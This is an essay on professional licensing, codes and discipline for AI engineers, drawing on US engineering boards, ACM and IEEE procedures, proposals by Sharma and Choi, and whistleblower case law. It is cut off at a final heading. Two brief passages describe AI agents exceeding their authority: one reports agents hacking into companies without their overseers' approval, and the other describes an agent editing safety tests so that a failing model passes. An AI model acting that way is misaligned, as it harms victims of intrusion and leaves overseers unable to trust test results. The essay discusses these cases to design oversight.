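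Software also changes faster than licensing exams. NCEES typically took three years to update an exam, and most states issued licences for life, so an engineer who graduated in 1970 could still be licensed for software in 2002. An AI exam on the same cycle would be out of date for most of the time it was in use. Boards could require engineers to renew their licences every year or two and examine them on subjects that change slowly, including statistics, test design and the duty to report. But a licence based on those subjects would be weaker evidence that its holder understands current models.

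The objection that licensing would give false assurance is harder to answer. *Not Now, Not Like This* points out that programmers have nothing like a building code, so signing off a program cannot mean the same as signing off a building. In most states the PE licence did not name a branch of engineering, and engineers judged for themselves whether they were competent to do a particular job. If people took a licensed engineer's signature as proof that a model was safe, they might use the model less carefully.

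A law could reduce this danger by limiting what the signature means. The engineer would certify that the company had run certain tests, that the report included all the results, and that the model had met the stated limits. Each of those claims can be checked. But the public might not notice the difference between "it passed these tests" and "it is safe," and companies would have a strong incentive to blur it in their advertising.

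Critics also objected that licensing would create barriers to entry. The fundamentals exam covered chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, and many good programmers had no computing degree, let alone an engineering one. The Rice professors feared that leading researchers, most of whom had no licence, would have to stop advising companies. Knight and Leveson argue that an exam most practitioners can pass will do little for software quality, while a hard one will shut out people the industry badly needs. Licensing bodies also have a financial interest in licensing, since they depend on fees and might see software engineers as "a good growth area", in the words of *Not Now, Not Like This*.

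The dilemma arises only if everybody needs a licence. If a company with 2,000 technical staff needed ten licensed people to approve its releases, the exam could be very hard without keeping the other 1,990 out of work. This would also settle whether to license the designers, the coders, the testers or the project managers, a question that Knight and Leveson thought unmanageable. But those ten people would carry a lot of legal risk. American courts had refused to hear malpractice claims against software engineers because they were not a licensed profession, and a licence would remove that protection. Insurance cost up to $50,000 a year in some professions. A law that created such a role would have to make the company pay for the insurance, because otherwise no sensible person would accept the job.

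Finally, software is sold across state and national borders. State licence fees ran from $80 to $200 a year, so an engineer who needed a licence in all fifty states would have paid between $4,000 and $10,000 annually. A national licence, or an agreement between states to accept each other's licences, would solve that problem. Foreign designers can be covered too, since a state can require a licensed engineer to approve any bridge on its territory, wherever the designer lives. A government could likewise require a licensed engineer's signature for any model that a company, foreign or domestic, sells to its citizens, but it could not do much about a model whose weights anybody can download.

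These replies show that a licence for AI engineers is possible, but not that it would work. Judging by the American record, the first question should be who would be required to hold one.

### The comparison with medicine

Supporters of an AI licence often cite doctors as the model. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) gives the best-known argument against this comparison. By then, at least 84 initiatives had published sets of ethical principles for AI, many of them similar to the four classic principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt, of the Oxford Internet Institute, argues that such principles guide doctors because medicine also has four things that AI development lacks.

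The first is a common aim, backed by fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to put another person's interests first. Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, but the aims of an AI developer, a customer and the people a system affects can conflict. Mittelstadt concludes that ethical decisions in AI become a competition between interests. In 2019 he saw "some cause for hope" in protests by Google's staff. There is less reason for hope now, because Google signed an agreement on classified military work in 2026 despite similar protests. Licensing can still work in professions that don't have patients, as it does in civil engineering.

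Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, required doctors to do what they judged best for patients. Respect for patients' own choices grew later, and much of the change followed scandals. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 was a response to Nazi experiments, and the Belmont Report of 1978 was a response to the Tuskegee study and others like it. Mittelstadt found the ACM and IEEE codes short and theoretical by comparison. AI engineers have a little more guidance in 2026, including ACM's worked cases, NSPE's opinions on AI and several draft oaths, but they have nothing close to a long record of decisions about what a developer should have done.

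Mittelstadt gives the absence of licensing as one reason why the law has not recognised software engineering as a profession with duties to the public. ACM gave the immaturity of the field as a reason not to license it. Together, these reasons are somewhat circular, because if licensing and a mature profession each have to come first, neither will happen. Texas did not wait for a mature profession before licensing engineers in 1937, although its legislators could rely on engineers who already knew how to pipe gas into a school safely.

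The third thing is a set of proven methods for turning principles into practice. Everyone may agree that a hiring model should be fair, but that doesn't settle which model to build. Suppose 50 of every 100 younger applicants meet the employer's standard, and 30 of every 100 older ones. A model that accepts exactly those who meet the standard will accept younger applicants more often, and a model that accepts both groups equally often will treat some equally qualified people differently. Hospitals have ethics committees, boards and precedents for such questions, and have tested and revised them over many years. AI companies now have more methods than they did in 2019, and commonly test models against written limits before release. Few of these methods are proven in Mittelstadt's sense, and the two experiments on the ACM code found no measurable effect on developers' choices.

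Accountability, the fourth, has changed more for companies than for individuals. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts duties on businesses that supply and use AI systems, but AI engineers still have no licence that a board can take away. Mittelstadt notes that people can rarely trace a fault in an AI system to one person, which makes it difficult to discipline individuals unless someone has to sign off on the release. For now, accountability falls on professionals who use AI, such as the engineer in NSPE's Case 24-2, rather than on the unlicensed people who built his drafting tool.

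## Designing a licence for AI engineers

Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, has the most detailed plan for an AI licence. Only licensed engineers could build commercial AI products, and a board could take away the licence of anyone who fell below its standards.

Sharma's opening example is the AI tools that developers rushed out for COVID-19. They built hundreds within months, and some went from start to use in as little as four weeks. One review tested 62 models for diagnosing the disease or predicting its course and found none fit for use with patients, although hospitals were already using such tools. Under her plan, the basic errors behind such tools would count as malpractice.

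### Sharma's plan, decision by decision

Sharma starts with degree courses, in which she would make safety, security and ethics compulsory. Many leading universities already teach similar AI degrees, but very few require any of these subjects. A student who starts a four-year degree in 2027 will graduate in 2031, so the plan also needs a route for people already working as AI engineers. Many of them trained in other subjects, so requiring a course would exclude fewer of them than requiring a degree.

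A federal body would issue the licence. States license most American professions, but AI products cross state lines, and the federal government already licenses pilots and the operators of nuclear reactors. Sharma wants members of the public on the board, and suggests giving non-practitioners half the seats. Practitioners who control a board can use it to keep competitors out. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that a state dental board could face antitrust claims unless the state had clearly set out the policy the board was enforcing and actively supervised it. An AI board run by staff from the largest companies could shut out start-ups by demanding experience that only a large company can offer.

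Lay members of the board can't simply speak for the public, because the public is divided. In one consultation that Sharma cites, 56 percent of participants wanted AI to prioritise marginalised communities and 25 percent did not. Lay members would be more useful for noticing when the engineers on the board were protecting one another.

The board would first have to define AI engineering. Sharma thinks the definition must include training a model, but would let the board decide whether it also includes compiling the data and testing the result. The choice greatly affects how many people would need a licence. *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) cites a 2019 estimate of 22,000 highly trained AI specialists worldwide, or up to 300,000 people if the count includes practitioners in wider technical teams. The choice also affects Ruth, who tests models but doesn't train them. If the definition excluded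 testing, she would have no licence to cite when she objected to a danger she had found, and her manager could give her work to anyone. A legislature should therefore decide whether testing counts, rather than leave that to the board.

Next, the board would write technical and ethical standards. Sharma's model is the manual that American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. One edition took six years, during which thousands of experts reviewed the research, tested draft criteria and invited public comment. She finds ACM's code thin by comparison. But ChatGPT did not exist six years ago, and a manual begun then would have missed most of what AI engineers now do. The board could instead publish short standards one at a time, starting with a rule that test reports include every failed test.

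Sharma also expects standards to make companies share safety information. Airlines once kept quiet about incidents, but their professional associations now encourage them to report safety problems to one another. An AI engineer could cite a similar standard when asking permission to tell colleagues outside her company about a fault. Her confidentiality agreement would still forbid the disclosure unless the licensing law overrode such agreements.

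The last part of the plan is discipline, with penalties like those medical boards impose. Sharma accepts that those boards punish too little, partly because they lack staff and money. She proposes funding the AI board properly and perhaps leaving enforcement to a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission.

### What a licence gives the engineer

Sharma said in an interview for *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers* (Gosier, 2026) that a profession would let engineers "dissent from a top-down order without having to resign". They could tell the employer that the order broke their profession's standards. Her article compares this to a hospital, which cannot make a doctor see twice as many patients if that would mean neglecting them. She also expects employers to pay for malpractice insurance, which would give them a financial reason not to ask for careless work.

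This works only if the law also stops Ruth's manager from giving the task to an unlicensed colleague. Even then, he could dismiss her later for some other stated reason.

Sharma told Gosier that getting there was "not a quick fix, like passing a law that AI engineers need licenses". Engineers at different companies would first need chances to meet, share what they know and build skills together, because professions develop that way. This fits what happened in Texas, which created a software licence before many software engineers wanted one. But the engineers who most need to discuss safety with each other are employed by competing companies that restrict what they can say. A law protecting those conversations could help years before any licensing exam was held.

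### The exemption for research and open source

Sharma would not require a licence in research labs or in scattered open-source communities. She argues that people there are not building systems for the public, just as a physician who studies a new treatment in a laboratory is not practising medicine. She allows that other rules for them may be justified.

Suppose a company trains a model from January to June, tests it in July and August, and plans to sell it in September. If the licence applies to anything a company intends to sell, the engineers need one in January. But the company can call the work research until it decides to sell, and outsiders could not easily prove otherwise. If the licence applies only to products on the market, unlicensed people can do everything up to September, including the training that made the model dangerous. Under this rule, a company that used the model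 only to speed up its own research might never need a licensed engineer.

The medical comparison fails here because an experimental drug can't leave the laboratory by itself. Someone can steal a model's weights, and an AI agent with internet access can do damage even if no customer uses it. Gosier reports that OpenAI's agents hacked into the technology company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, and describes agents that break into organisations without their overseers' approval. The harm to the victim is the same whether or not the agent is on sale. The exemption is also hard to reconcile with Sharma's main argument that the law should act before a dangerous system exists.

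A narrower exemption could end as soon as researchers spend more than, say, $10 million on a training run, connect the model to the internet, or let people outside the research team use it. Students and most academics would remain exempt. A spending limit would miss a cheap model built for dangerous biology, so the board would also need the power to exclude particular kinds of research from the exemption.

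The exemption for open-source work should likewise cover volunteers but not employees who publish weights for a company. Sharma imagines the profession banning the open release of highly capable models, so that Meta could not force its engineers to take part. That ban would only work if Meta's engineers needed a licence even when Meta gives the model away. A volunteer who retrained the published weights to remove the safeguards would still be exempt, which is a good reason to require approval before the company releases the model.

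### Choi's objection

American courts judge most people by what a reasonable person would have done, and the jury decides what was reasonable. But they judge doctors and lawyers by the customary practice of their profession. Expert witnesses describe the custom, and the jury cannot find the custom itself careless. Sharma wants the same standard for AI engineers. It would protect careful engineers from juries that don't understand the work and leave room for minority views with responsible support.

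Choi's argument is almost the reverse of Sharma's summary, in which the lack of agreed standards counts against a professional standard of care. He thinks courts need the customary standard most where experts disagree, because there is then no single right way to do the work. He sets three conditions for using it:

- The work requires judgement because the science is uncertain.
- Competent people will sometimes cause serious harm.
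- Society needs the service even so.

AI meets the second condition easily. Choi finds the case for the first weaker than it is for ordinary software. The people who build a neural network choose its structure, settings and data, often by copying what worked before, and the training process determines the rest. Tests then produce error rates that others can compare. Experts may eventually agree on how to do all this, and courts could then ask whether an engineer had taken reasonable care. Choi accepts that much of the work still depends on trial and error.

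The third condition is decisive for Choi. Writing in 2024, he did not think that society depended on AI services the way it depends on doctors, and he compared AI to early aviation. American law once held aircraft operators strictly liable, meaning they had to pay for the harm they caused however careful they had been. It relaxed this rule as flying became safer and more common. Choi would apply strict liability to AI in the short term.

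Sharma replies that a profession would force the field to mature, but that doesn't answer Choi's point that the public shouldn't bear the losses from accidents caused by a service it could do without. Choi's point may weaken over time, because once a hospital relies on a model to run its wards, withdrawing the model would hurt patients too.

Sharma and Choi also disagree about what a licence does in court. Sharma argues that courts won't apply the customary standard without a licence, and cites a 1992 ruling that malpractice depends on the higher standards that a profession and its licensing rules impose. Choi replies that a licence is neither necessary nor sufficient, since courts were already treating doctors and lawyers as professionals when their training and ethics were unsettled. Sharma seems right about how courts have treated computer consultants. A legislature that wants a particular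 standard should write it into the law rather than leave courts to infer it from the licence.

Suppose a customer of Ruth's company uses the new model to hurt someone. Under strict liability, the company pays. Under ordinary reasonable care, a jury decides whether it was reasonable to release a model over the limit and fix it six weeks later. Under the customary standard, the company's conduct is compared with that of other AI companies, so if they all release first and fix later, Ruth's manager has a defence. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, AI developers may face far greater liability under reasonable care than under the customary standard. Companies might therefore support licensing for the protection it brings. To avoid rewarding bad habits, the board should write its standards first, and the law should protect only engineers who meet them.

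### Quality and price

Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations. Critics say that licensing keeps people out and raises costs without improving the service. Some requirements are hard to defend. According to Sharma, cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Defenders reply that critics generalise from absurd cases and have not shown that licensing as a whole hurts consumers. Even harsh critics accept that some licences do more good than harm, especially where customers cannot judge the work for themselves.

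AI fits that description, so a benefit from licensing is plausible but not proven. Sharma doesn't estimate how much licensing changes quality or prices, and her COVID-19 example shows that the tools were bad, but not that licensed engineers would have built better ones. Licensing could also restrict the supply of engineers, since doctors have used their boards to preserve a shortage of doctors.

Drafters can at least work out how much a licence would have to reduce risk to justify its cost. For example, if licensing raised pay by 10 percent at a company with 2,000 technical staff who each cost $400,000 a year, it would cost the company $80 million a year. Ten licensed people who approve releases, at $1 million each including insurance, would cost $10 million. If the company had a one-in-fifty chance each year of an accident that cost other people $5 billion, the average loss would be $100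 million a year. The ten approvers would then be worth paying for if they reduced the risk by a tenth, whereas licensing everyone would have to reduce it by four fifths.

These figures are invented, and some of the $80 million is a transfer to the engineers rather than a loss to society. But the comparison doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. When nobody knows how well a licence works, it is safer to start by requiring one of only a few people.

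### Registration through public contracts

BCS, the British professional body for IT, has around 70,000 members and keeps a public register of professionals it has assessed. It can remove people from the register, but "we can't stop people from practising", it admitted in UKAuthority's *BCS advocates that unethical tech leaders should be struck off*. It would like the government to make chartered status, its higher grade, a regularly renewed licence to practise in areas such as AI.

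BCS's *Trustworthy Technology* (2025) makes the more modest proposal that registration become a condition of all technology jobs in the public sector, including those at contractors. The requirement would start with lead and senior staff. Private companies could still hire unregistered staff for other work.

Requiring registered engineers on government contracts would address the lack of demand that undermined the Texas licence and the British chartered title. A government buys enough technology to create that demand by itself, and it may not need a new law to change its contracts. But an AI company could register a few senior people for its government work and leave everyone else unregistered, and a company with no public contracts would be unaffected.

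BCS, which would run the register it recommends, supports its case with a YouGov poll of 2,202 British adults in August 2025. Some 85 percent agreed that IT professionals who work on systems affecting the public should have to join a register and follow an independent code, and 82 percent wanted registered or chartered status for high-impact AI roles. The poll shows that the idea is popular, but it is weaker evidence that people would pay for it, because the question, as BCS reports it, compares IT staff to doctors and lawyers and mentions no cost.

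Public contracts would be a good place to collect the missing evidence on licensing. A government could require registered staff on a randomly chosen half of its new AI contracts for two years, then compare bid prices and user-reported faults between the two halves. If registration raised prices by 8 percent and faults stayed the same, ministers could drop the requirement before it spread.

### One licensed signature for each release

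Under another design, only the person who approves a release needs a licence. Sharma supports this with the case of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, where walkways collapsed in 1981 and killed 114 people. An engineer had approved an unsafe design change by telephone or in conversation, without written checks, assuming a colleague would catch any mistake. He later argued that each engineer was responsible for his own part. The American Society of Civil Engineers held that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for all of it.

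Sharma would apply the same rule to AI, making whoever gives final approval responsible for everything from the choice of data to the last safety test. This would prevent members of a large team from shifting blame to one another.

The approver can't personally check the work of hundreds of people, so holding her responsible for all of it is fair only if she can see every test result, order further tests and stop the release. Her pay should not depend on the release date.

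The company might also look for a more agreeable approver. Suppose it employs ten approvers, and each has a 20 percent chance of approving a particular unsafe model. If they decide independently and the company can ask them all, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. A licence binds every replacement, but it doesn't make them equally strict. The law could let the board choose the approver for each release. It could also make the first refusal final unless an independent reviewer overturned it. This would keep the chance of approval at 20 percent and give the company a way to challenge a mistaken refusal.

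### Licences for companies

The official proposal closest to an AI licence is a New York State Assembly bill, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act* (January 2025). It would license operators, meaning whoever distributes a high-risk AI system and controls its development. Engineers would not need licences of their own, except perhaps those who develop autonomous weapons.

Each operator would need a way to shut its system down and an ethics board of at least five people, none of them an officer or director of the company. The board would report every year on all possible uses of the system, however unlikely. Listing them all may be feasible for a program that controls a water plant, but nobody could list every possible use of a chatbot.

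The operator would also need the state's written consent before it changed how the system makes decisions. The state would have 30 business days to answer, and no answer would count as consent. Error corrections and security improvements would not need consent. Ruth's manager would have to work out whether his six-week fix needed consent. If it did, customers might keep using the unsafe model for another six weeks while the state considered the fix.

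Like Sharma's exemption, the bill leaves a gap before release, because systems other than autonomous weapons need a licence only once they are in use for their intended purpose.

Legilist's *A 3356* shows the bill still in committee, with its last action in January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8195* is an earlier version from the previous session. New York has meanwhile passed a lighter law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. It will require AI developers to register with a new state office and pay a fee, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025), but registration involves no test of competence. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists the RAISE Act among the state laws on AI developers enacted by August 2026, none of which licenses individual engineers.

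Many other state measures on AI and professional licences concern AI that does the work of licensed professionals. By April 2026, five states had passed laws on therapy chatbots, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending Business and Professions Code* records a California law on AI systems that imply they hold a professional licence. A therapy chatbot may therefore face licensing rules even if the people who built it do not.

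Sharma opposes licensing companies instead of engineers because talent would gather at the few licensed companies, whereas an engineer with her own licence could leave and start a competitor. This is a fair point about competition, but only the company can take some precautions, such as paying for better security around its model weights or delaying a product. A company licence could require a licensed person to approve each release. The company would then have to fund precautions, and the approver would have to refuse a release when necessary.

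The designs have different effects on the same model, depending on what the company does with it.

| What the company does | Sharma's licence | BCS registration | Licensed approver | New York bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains the model and keeps it for research | Probably exempt | Not covered | Not covered unless the law treats internal use as a release | Not covered until the model is in use |
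| Sells it to a public hospital | Engineers need licences | Technology staff on the contract must register | One licensed person must approve | Company needs a licence |
| Publishes the weights for free | Unclear | Not covered | One licensed person must approve, if the law treats this as a release | The website that hosts the system may count as its operator |

### When AI writes the code

AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs. If the law required a licence to write code for an AI product, it would cover a shrinking part of the work, and a company could avoid it by having AI write the remaining code too. A licence therefore has to cover decisions that people still make, such as starting a training run, giving an AI agent access to a system or approving a release.

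Licensed professions already let unlicensed assistants work under a supervisor who answers for what they do, and a law could treat AI agents the same way. NSPE's ethics board took much the same view of the engineer who sealed plans that an AI tool had drafted. He could have read those plans carefully in a few days. But if AI agents made 20,000 changes to a lab's code before a release, one engineer spending ten minutes on each change would need about two years to read them all.

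She could read a random sample instead. If 1 percent of the changes contain a fault that she would recognise, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one, and would take her about 50 hours to read. This is a reasonable way to find out whether the agents' work is careless, but if only one change were dangerous, the sample would have just a 1.5 percent chance of including it.

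The approver therefore has to rely mainly on tests, which is also a problem if AI agents wrote them. An agent that can edit both the model's code and its safety tests could make a failing model pass, accidentally or deliberately. The licensing standards could forbid giving an agent both kinds of access and make a named engineer responsible for which people and agents can change the safety tests. She could check this from the access records in an afternoon, however much code the agents had written.

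Even complete control of the code would not be enough, because, as Choi explains, a neural network's behaviour comes mostly from its data and training, and its builders write little conventional code. The New York bill requires consent for certain changes to a system's source code. A company could retrain its model on new data without changing the code and argue that it needed no consent, although the model now behaved quite differently. An approver's signature should apply to one trained version of a model and lapse when the company retrains it.

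## Enforcing a code and protecting those who follow it

Suppose Ruth's manager releases the model even though it exceeds the company's limit, and she files a complaint against him with ACM. ACM can hear the complaint because he is a member. He could have her dismissed in an afternoon, but the case could easily take most of a year, and even if she wins, the heaviest penalty would leave him in his job.

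### A complaint to ACM, step by step

The ACM code is part of the *Bylaws of the Association for Computing Machinery*. The enforcement policy that ACM published in 2022 describes what happens when someone reports a breach.

Ruth would normally have 180 days from the violation to complain to ACM. That is plenty of time if the violation is a release whose date she knows. But if she discovers a year later that her manager left a failed test out of a report, the chair of ACM's ethics committee decides whether to consider her complaint. The chair can also open a case without a complaint.

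The chair then decides whether the complaint falls within the policy, and can drop it at his or her sole discretion. The usual reasons are that it contains too few facts or was made in bad faith. ACM can also decline a dispute in which another organisation has "a more substantial interest", or wait until that organisation has dealt with it. Ruth's employer plainly has such an interest, so ACM could leave the company to investigate a release it wanted.

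Whatever the chair decides, the manager receives a copy of the complaint. Under the enforcement policy, retaliation is inconsistent with the code, so Ruth could file a second complaint if he punished her for the first. It would go through the same procedure.

If the chair takes up the case, ACM can offer the manager a confidential settlement or begin an inquiry, which it tries to finish within six months. The investigators can interview people, read documents and consult experts. But ACM is a private society and cannot force the company to hand over its test results. Ruth may not be allowed to hand them over herself. ACM's code lets her show evidence of a violation to "appropriate authorities", and ACM might consider itself one, but her employment contract probably doesn't contain that exception.

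After the inquiry, the chair decides whether the manager broke the code and recommends a penalty, from a letter of admonishment to expulsion. If the manager disagrees, ACM's governing Council hears the case in private. The Council votes by secret ballot on whether he more likely than not broke the code, and whether the breach shows a lack of integrity or gives some other reasonable cause for a penalty.

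At least three quarters of all Council members must vote for a penalty, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. On a council of 16 with three people away, 12 of the 13 present would have to agree. The chair can instead offer a hearing before three randomly chosen Council members, where two votes are enough. A manager with a weak case would be better off refusing, because the full Council needs a larger majority to impose a penalty.

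The inquiry can take six months, the hearing needs 30 days' notice, and the manager then has 30 days to appeal and may wait another 60 for an answer. Ruth had a week before the release, and these steps could take about ten months, not counting the chair's first review or the wait for a Council meeting.

ACM has since changed parts of this procedure, and it finished updating the policy in March 2024, according to its *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics*. The report describes subcommittees of the ethics committee that investigate and decide complaints. Appeals now go to an ACM committee instead of ACM's president, and the person appealing has to supply new material or information that might lead to a different decision. As far as the ethics committee knew in June 2024, only four of its 21 members came from industry, so it might need outside help to judge a release, though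 it is well placed to judge a plagiarised paper.

### Few cases, mostly secret

Communications of the ACM reported in 2023 that ACM received five to ten complaints a year under its code after the 2018 revision. Two to five of those each year were within the policy's scope and had enough evidence to investigate. ACM has roughly 100,000 members, so that is at most one investigation a year for every 20,000 members. The count may be low because members behave well, or because few of them think a complaint is worth the trouble.

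Most of ACM's disciplinary work concerns publishing. ACM's *Ethics and Plagiarism Update* counts 82 new claims of publication misconduct in the 2025 financial year, of which 62 were about authorship, including plagiarism. ACM can investigate these cases because it owns the journals and has the papers, but it has no comparable control or access when a company releases a model.

Under the 2022 policy, ACM expects everyone involved in a complaint to keep it confidential, and breaking that confidence may itself violate the code. Ruth could talk to a lawyer and her immediate family if they also agreed to keep it confidential. When the case closed, ACM would tell her to destroy her documents. ACM may announce the result to its members but doesn't have to.

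ACM did announce the expulsion of a computer engineering professor at the University of Florida. Its Council voted unanimously in June 2021 to revoke his membership for repeated violations of the code, according to *Upholding ACM's Principles* in *Communications of the ACM*.

There are good reasons for some secrecy. ACM has found that even a suspected investigation can damage an innocent person's career, and it wants people who commit minor violations to learn from them and return. In 2023 ACM consulted its members on a draft policy that would let it tell more people, including the offender's employer, about serious cases. A law firm warned that the risk of a defamation claim would be "significant".

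Telling the employer makes sense when a professor has harassed students at a conference, because the university may not know. It would do much less in Ruth's case, since her company already knows that the manager released the model and may have given him a bonus for it. Customers, regulators and any company thinking of hiring him are the ones who need to hear about the breach. For a code meant to protect the public, a better compromise would be to keep complaints secret until someone has ruled on them, and then publish every serious breach involving public safety.

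### What expulsion costs

Besides expulsion, penalties can include bans from attending events, publishing, reviewing papers, holding volunteer posts and receiving awards, according to SIGCHI, ACM's group for people who study how humans use computers. ACM keeps a restricted database of offenders, which conference organisers check before they appoint anyone. ACM's *Penalties for Publication Violations* sets a five-year ban from every ACM journal and conference for the worst publication offences.

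A five-year publishing ban is a severe punishment for a professor who needs publications to win grants, but an engineer who builds products may never submit a paper to ACM. Engineers who do publish can submit their work elsewhere, because several of the main machine learning conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML, do not belong to ACM. Under such a ban, Ruth's manager would keep his salary, his shares and his authority over the next release.

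He could also leave before ACM expelled him. Under the bylaws, a membership lapses if the dues remain unpaid for more than 15 days.

### Bodies that can stop someone working

State engineering boards have much more power. Anyone can usually file a complaint, and boards in the largest states deal with hundreds a year, though many concern unlicensed practice or missed training rather than dangerous work. A board can typically demand documents, fine an engineer, and suspend or revoke the engineer's licence. After the Hyatt Regency walkways collapsed, Missouri's board took more than four years to revoke the licences of the two engineers it held responsible. This suggests that even a board with legal powers is poorly suited to stopping the release of an AI system.

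The Dutch banking tribunal can punish bankers who break their compulsory oath, even though they never had to pass a licensing exam. Herregodts and Winter, in a 2024 report from the University of Groningen, describe the director of the foundation that runs the system as its gatekeeper. The director can drop a report about a banker, offer a settlement or bring a complaint before the disciplinary committee. The committee can fine bankers up to €25,000 and ban them from the sector for up to three years.

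| | ACM | US state engineering board | Dutch banking tribunal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it disciplines | Members | Licensed engineers | Bank staff under the oath |
| Who can complain | Anyone | Usually anyone | Anyone, including a bank |
| Heaviest penalty | Expulsion and bans from ACM activities | Loss of the licence | A ban from banking for up to three years |
| What the public learns | Often nothing | Usually the name and the penalty | The ruling, without the name |

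The Dutch model is attractive for AI because it separates discipline from licensing. A legislature could require AI companies to employ only people who accept a code and the authority of a tribunal, without first deciding what a licensing exam should cover. If the tribunal then banned Ruth's manager, he would lose his job, and other companies in the country could not hire him for similar work.

But a tribunal of this kind needs the companies' cooperation. Dutch banks finance the foundation and report many of the cases themselves. According to TaxLive, a Dutch tax news site, the foundation is now closing and blames the banks for frustrating its work. Whether or not the banks are at fault, an AI tribunal should have its own income, perhaps from a levy set by law, and should accept reports directly from engineers. The separate public agency that Sharma suggests for enforcement would have similar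 independence.

### IEEE and the BART engineers

Engineers can lose their jobs for following a code, and punishing people who break it does not protect them. In 1972 the Bay Area Rapid Transit district (BART), which was building an automated railway around San Francisco, dismissed three engineers, Holger Hjortsvang, Robert Bruder and Max Blankenzee. They had worried that the train control system was unsafe and that nobody was testing it properly. When their managers did not act, they took their concerns to a member of BART's board, and the matter reached the newspapers. The board sided with management. That October, a few weeks after the line opened, a fault in the control system sent a train off the end of the track at Fremont, injuring several people.

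The engineers sued, and in January 1975 IEEE submitted a brief to the court arguing that an engineer's employment contract includes an unwritten term requiring the engineer to protect the public. On this view, an employer who dismisses an engineer for doing so breaks the contract. The court never ruled on the argument because the three engineers settled, reportedly for a total of $75,000. They had weakened their case by at first denying to their managers that they were behind the complaints. An engineer who may end up in court should put her concerns in writing under her own name if she can.

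In 1978 the IEEE committee that later became IEEE SSIT gave the three engineers its first award for outstanding service in the public interest. IEEE also set up a procedure for supporting members who got into trouble for following the code. In 1996 its ethics committee opened a hotline for engineers with ethical problems at work, but IEEE closed it within about a year and later barred the committee from giving advice to individuals.

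IEEE now has a reporting line that accepts anonymous complaints about breaches of its code, but only those about IEEE's own business and activities. IEEE will not review a report about a member's employer, and it tells members who want help with one to "seek their own counsel or consult their employers". If Ruth told IEEE about the release, it would refer her to her own counsel or back to the people who had ignored her. IEEE also cannot make a company respect its ban on retaliation.

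IEEE has reason to be cautious, because a society that advises an engineer badly could face a lawsuit from her or her company, and it will often hear only one side of the dispute. But IEEE asks its members to disclose dangers promptly, so it should bear some of the cost when they do. A society the size of ACM could raise about $1 million a year by adding $10 to each member's dues. If supporting a dismissed engineer cost $200,000 in legal fees and living expenses, the money would pay for five cases a year. The society could ask an independent lawyer to choose the cases, so it would not have to judge every workplace quarrel itself.

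### When a court will listen to a code

Most employees in the United States work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. Many state courts make an exception for dismissals that violate public policy. To rely on this exception, an engineer dismissed for following her professional code has to convince the court that the code expresses public policy and not only her profession's standards.

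The leading case is *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical*, which the New Jersey Supreme Court decided in 1980. Grace Pierce, a doctor, led medical research at the company. She objected to developing a diarrhoea medicine for infants and elderly people because it contained a lot of saccharin, which scientists then suspected of causing cancer. The company took her off the project. She regarded this as a demotion, resigned and sued.

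The court held that employees could sue if an employer dismissed them contrary to "a clear mandate of public policy". It said a professional code could sometimes supply such a mandate, but a code serving only the profession's own interests probably could not. Pierce had relied on the Hippocratic oath, and she lost because the court found nothing in it that clearly forbade her to continue the research, particularly since the company needed the government's permission before testing the medicine on people. The judges did not want a single doctor to decide, on grounds of conscience, whether a project went ahead.

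Later courts have disagreed about which codes can establish public policy. In *Suchodolski v. Michigan Consolidated Gas* (1982), an auditor said his employer had dismissed him for reporting poor management, and he cited the code of the Institute of Internal Auditors. Michigan's Supreme Court held that a private association's code does not establish public policy. Michigan courts would probably rule the same way if an ACM member cited the ACM's code.

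Colorado's Supreme Court was more generous in *Rocky Mountain Hospital v. Mariani* (1996), allowing an accountant who had objected to her employer's accounts to rely on her profession's rules of conduct. The court looked for rules that served the public and clearly required or prohibited particular conduct. It also helped her case that a state board had adopted the rules.

On this test, Ruth could argue that the ACM code's duty to report major risks is a clear instruction, because it uses "must". She would have more trouble with the line that whistleblowing "may be necessary", because an employer's lawyer could argue that the code did not require what the engineer did.

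Many of the largest AI companies are in California, where a code on its own is unlikely to be enough. The state's Supreme Court held in *Gantt v. Sentry Insurance* (1992) that the public policy has to come from a constitution or a statute. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), it also accepted safety regulations made under a statute. The inspector who brought that case said his company had dismissed him for objecting when it shipped aircraft parts that had failed inspection. His position was very like Ruth's, but he could point to federal rules on aircraft safety.

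A strict duty can count against the person who obeys it. Roger Balla, a lawyer for a company that sold kidney dialysis equipment, was dismissed after he said he would do whatever was necessary to stop it selling faulty machines. In *Balla v. Gambro* (1991), the Illinois Supreme Court refused to let him sue. The court reasoned that lawyers' rules already required him to report the danger, so he did not need the prospect of damages to encourage him. Courts in other states have rejected this reasoning for company lawyers, and the decision depended partly on the special trust between lawyers and clients. The case still shows why drafters shouldn't assume that a mandatory duty brings legal protection.

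A legislature can remove most of this uncertainty. New Jersey's whistleblower law of 1986 protects health professionals who object to patient care that violates a professional code of ethics. A similar clause for AI engineers would let them use a professional society's code as a legal defence. The clause should name the edition of the code, so that a private society could not change the law by revising its rules.

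Without such a law, an engineer can ask for a contract in which the company promises not to dismiss or demote her for reporting a danger as the code requires. IEEE wanted the court to find this term in the BART engineers' contracts, but it is far easier to enforce when both sides have signed it. Senior researchers whom several companies want to hire could probably get this promise, but a junior tester would need the society to negotiate it for everybody.

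### What California's whistleblower law covers

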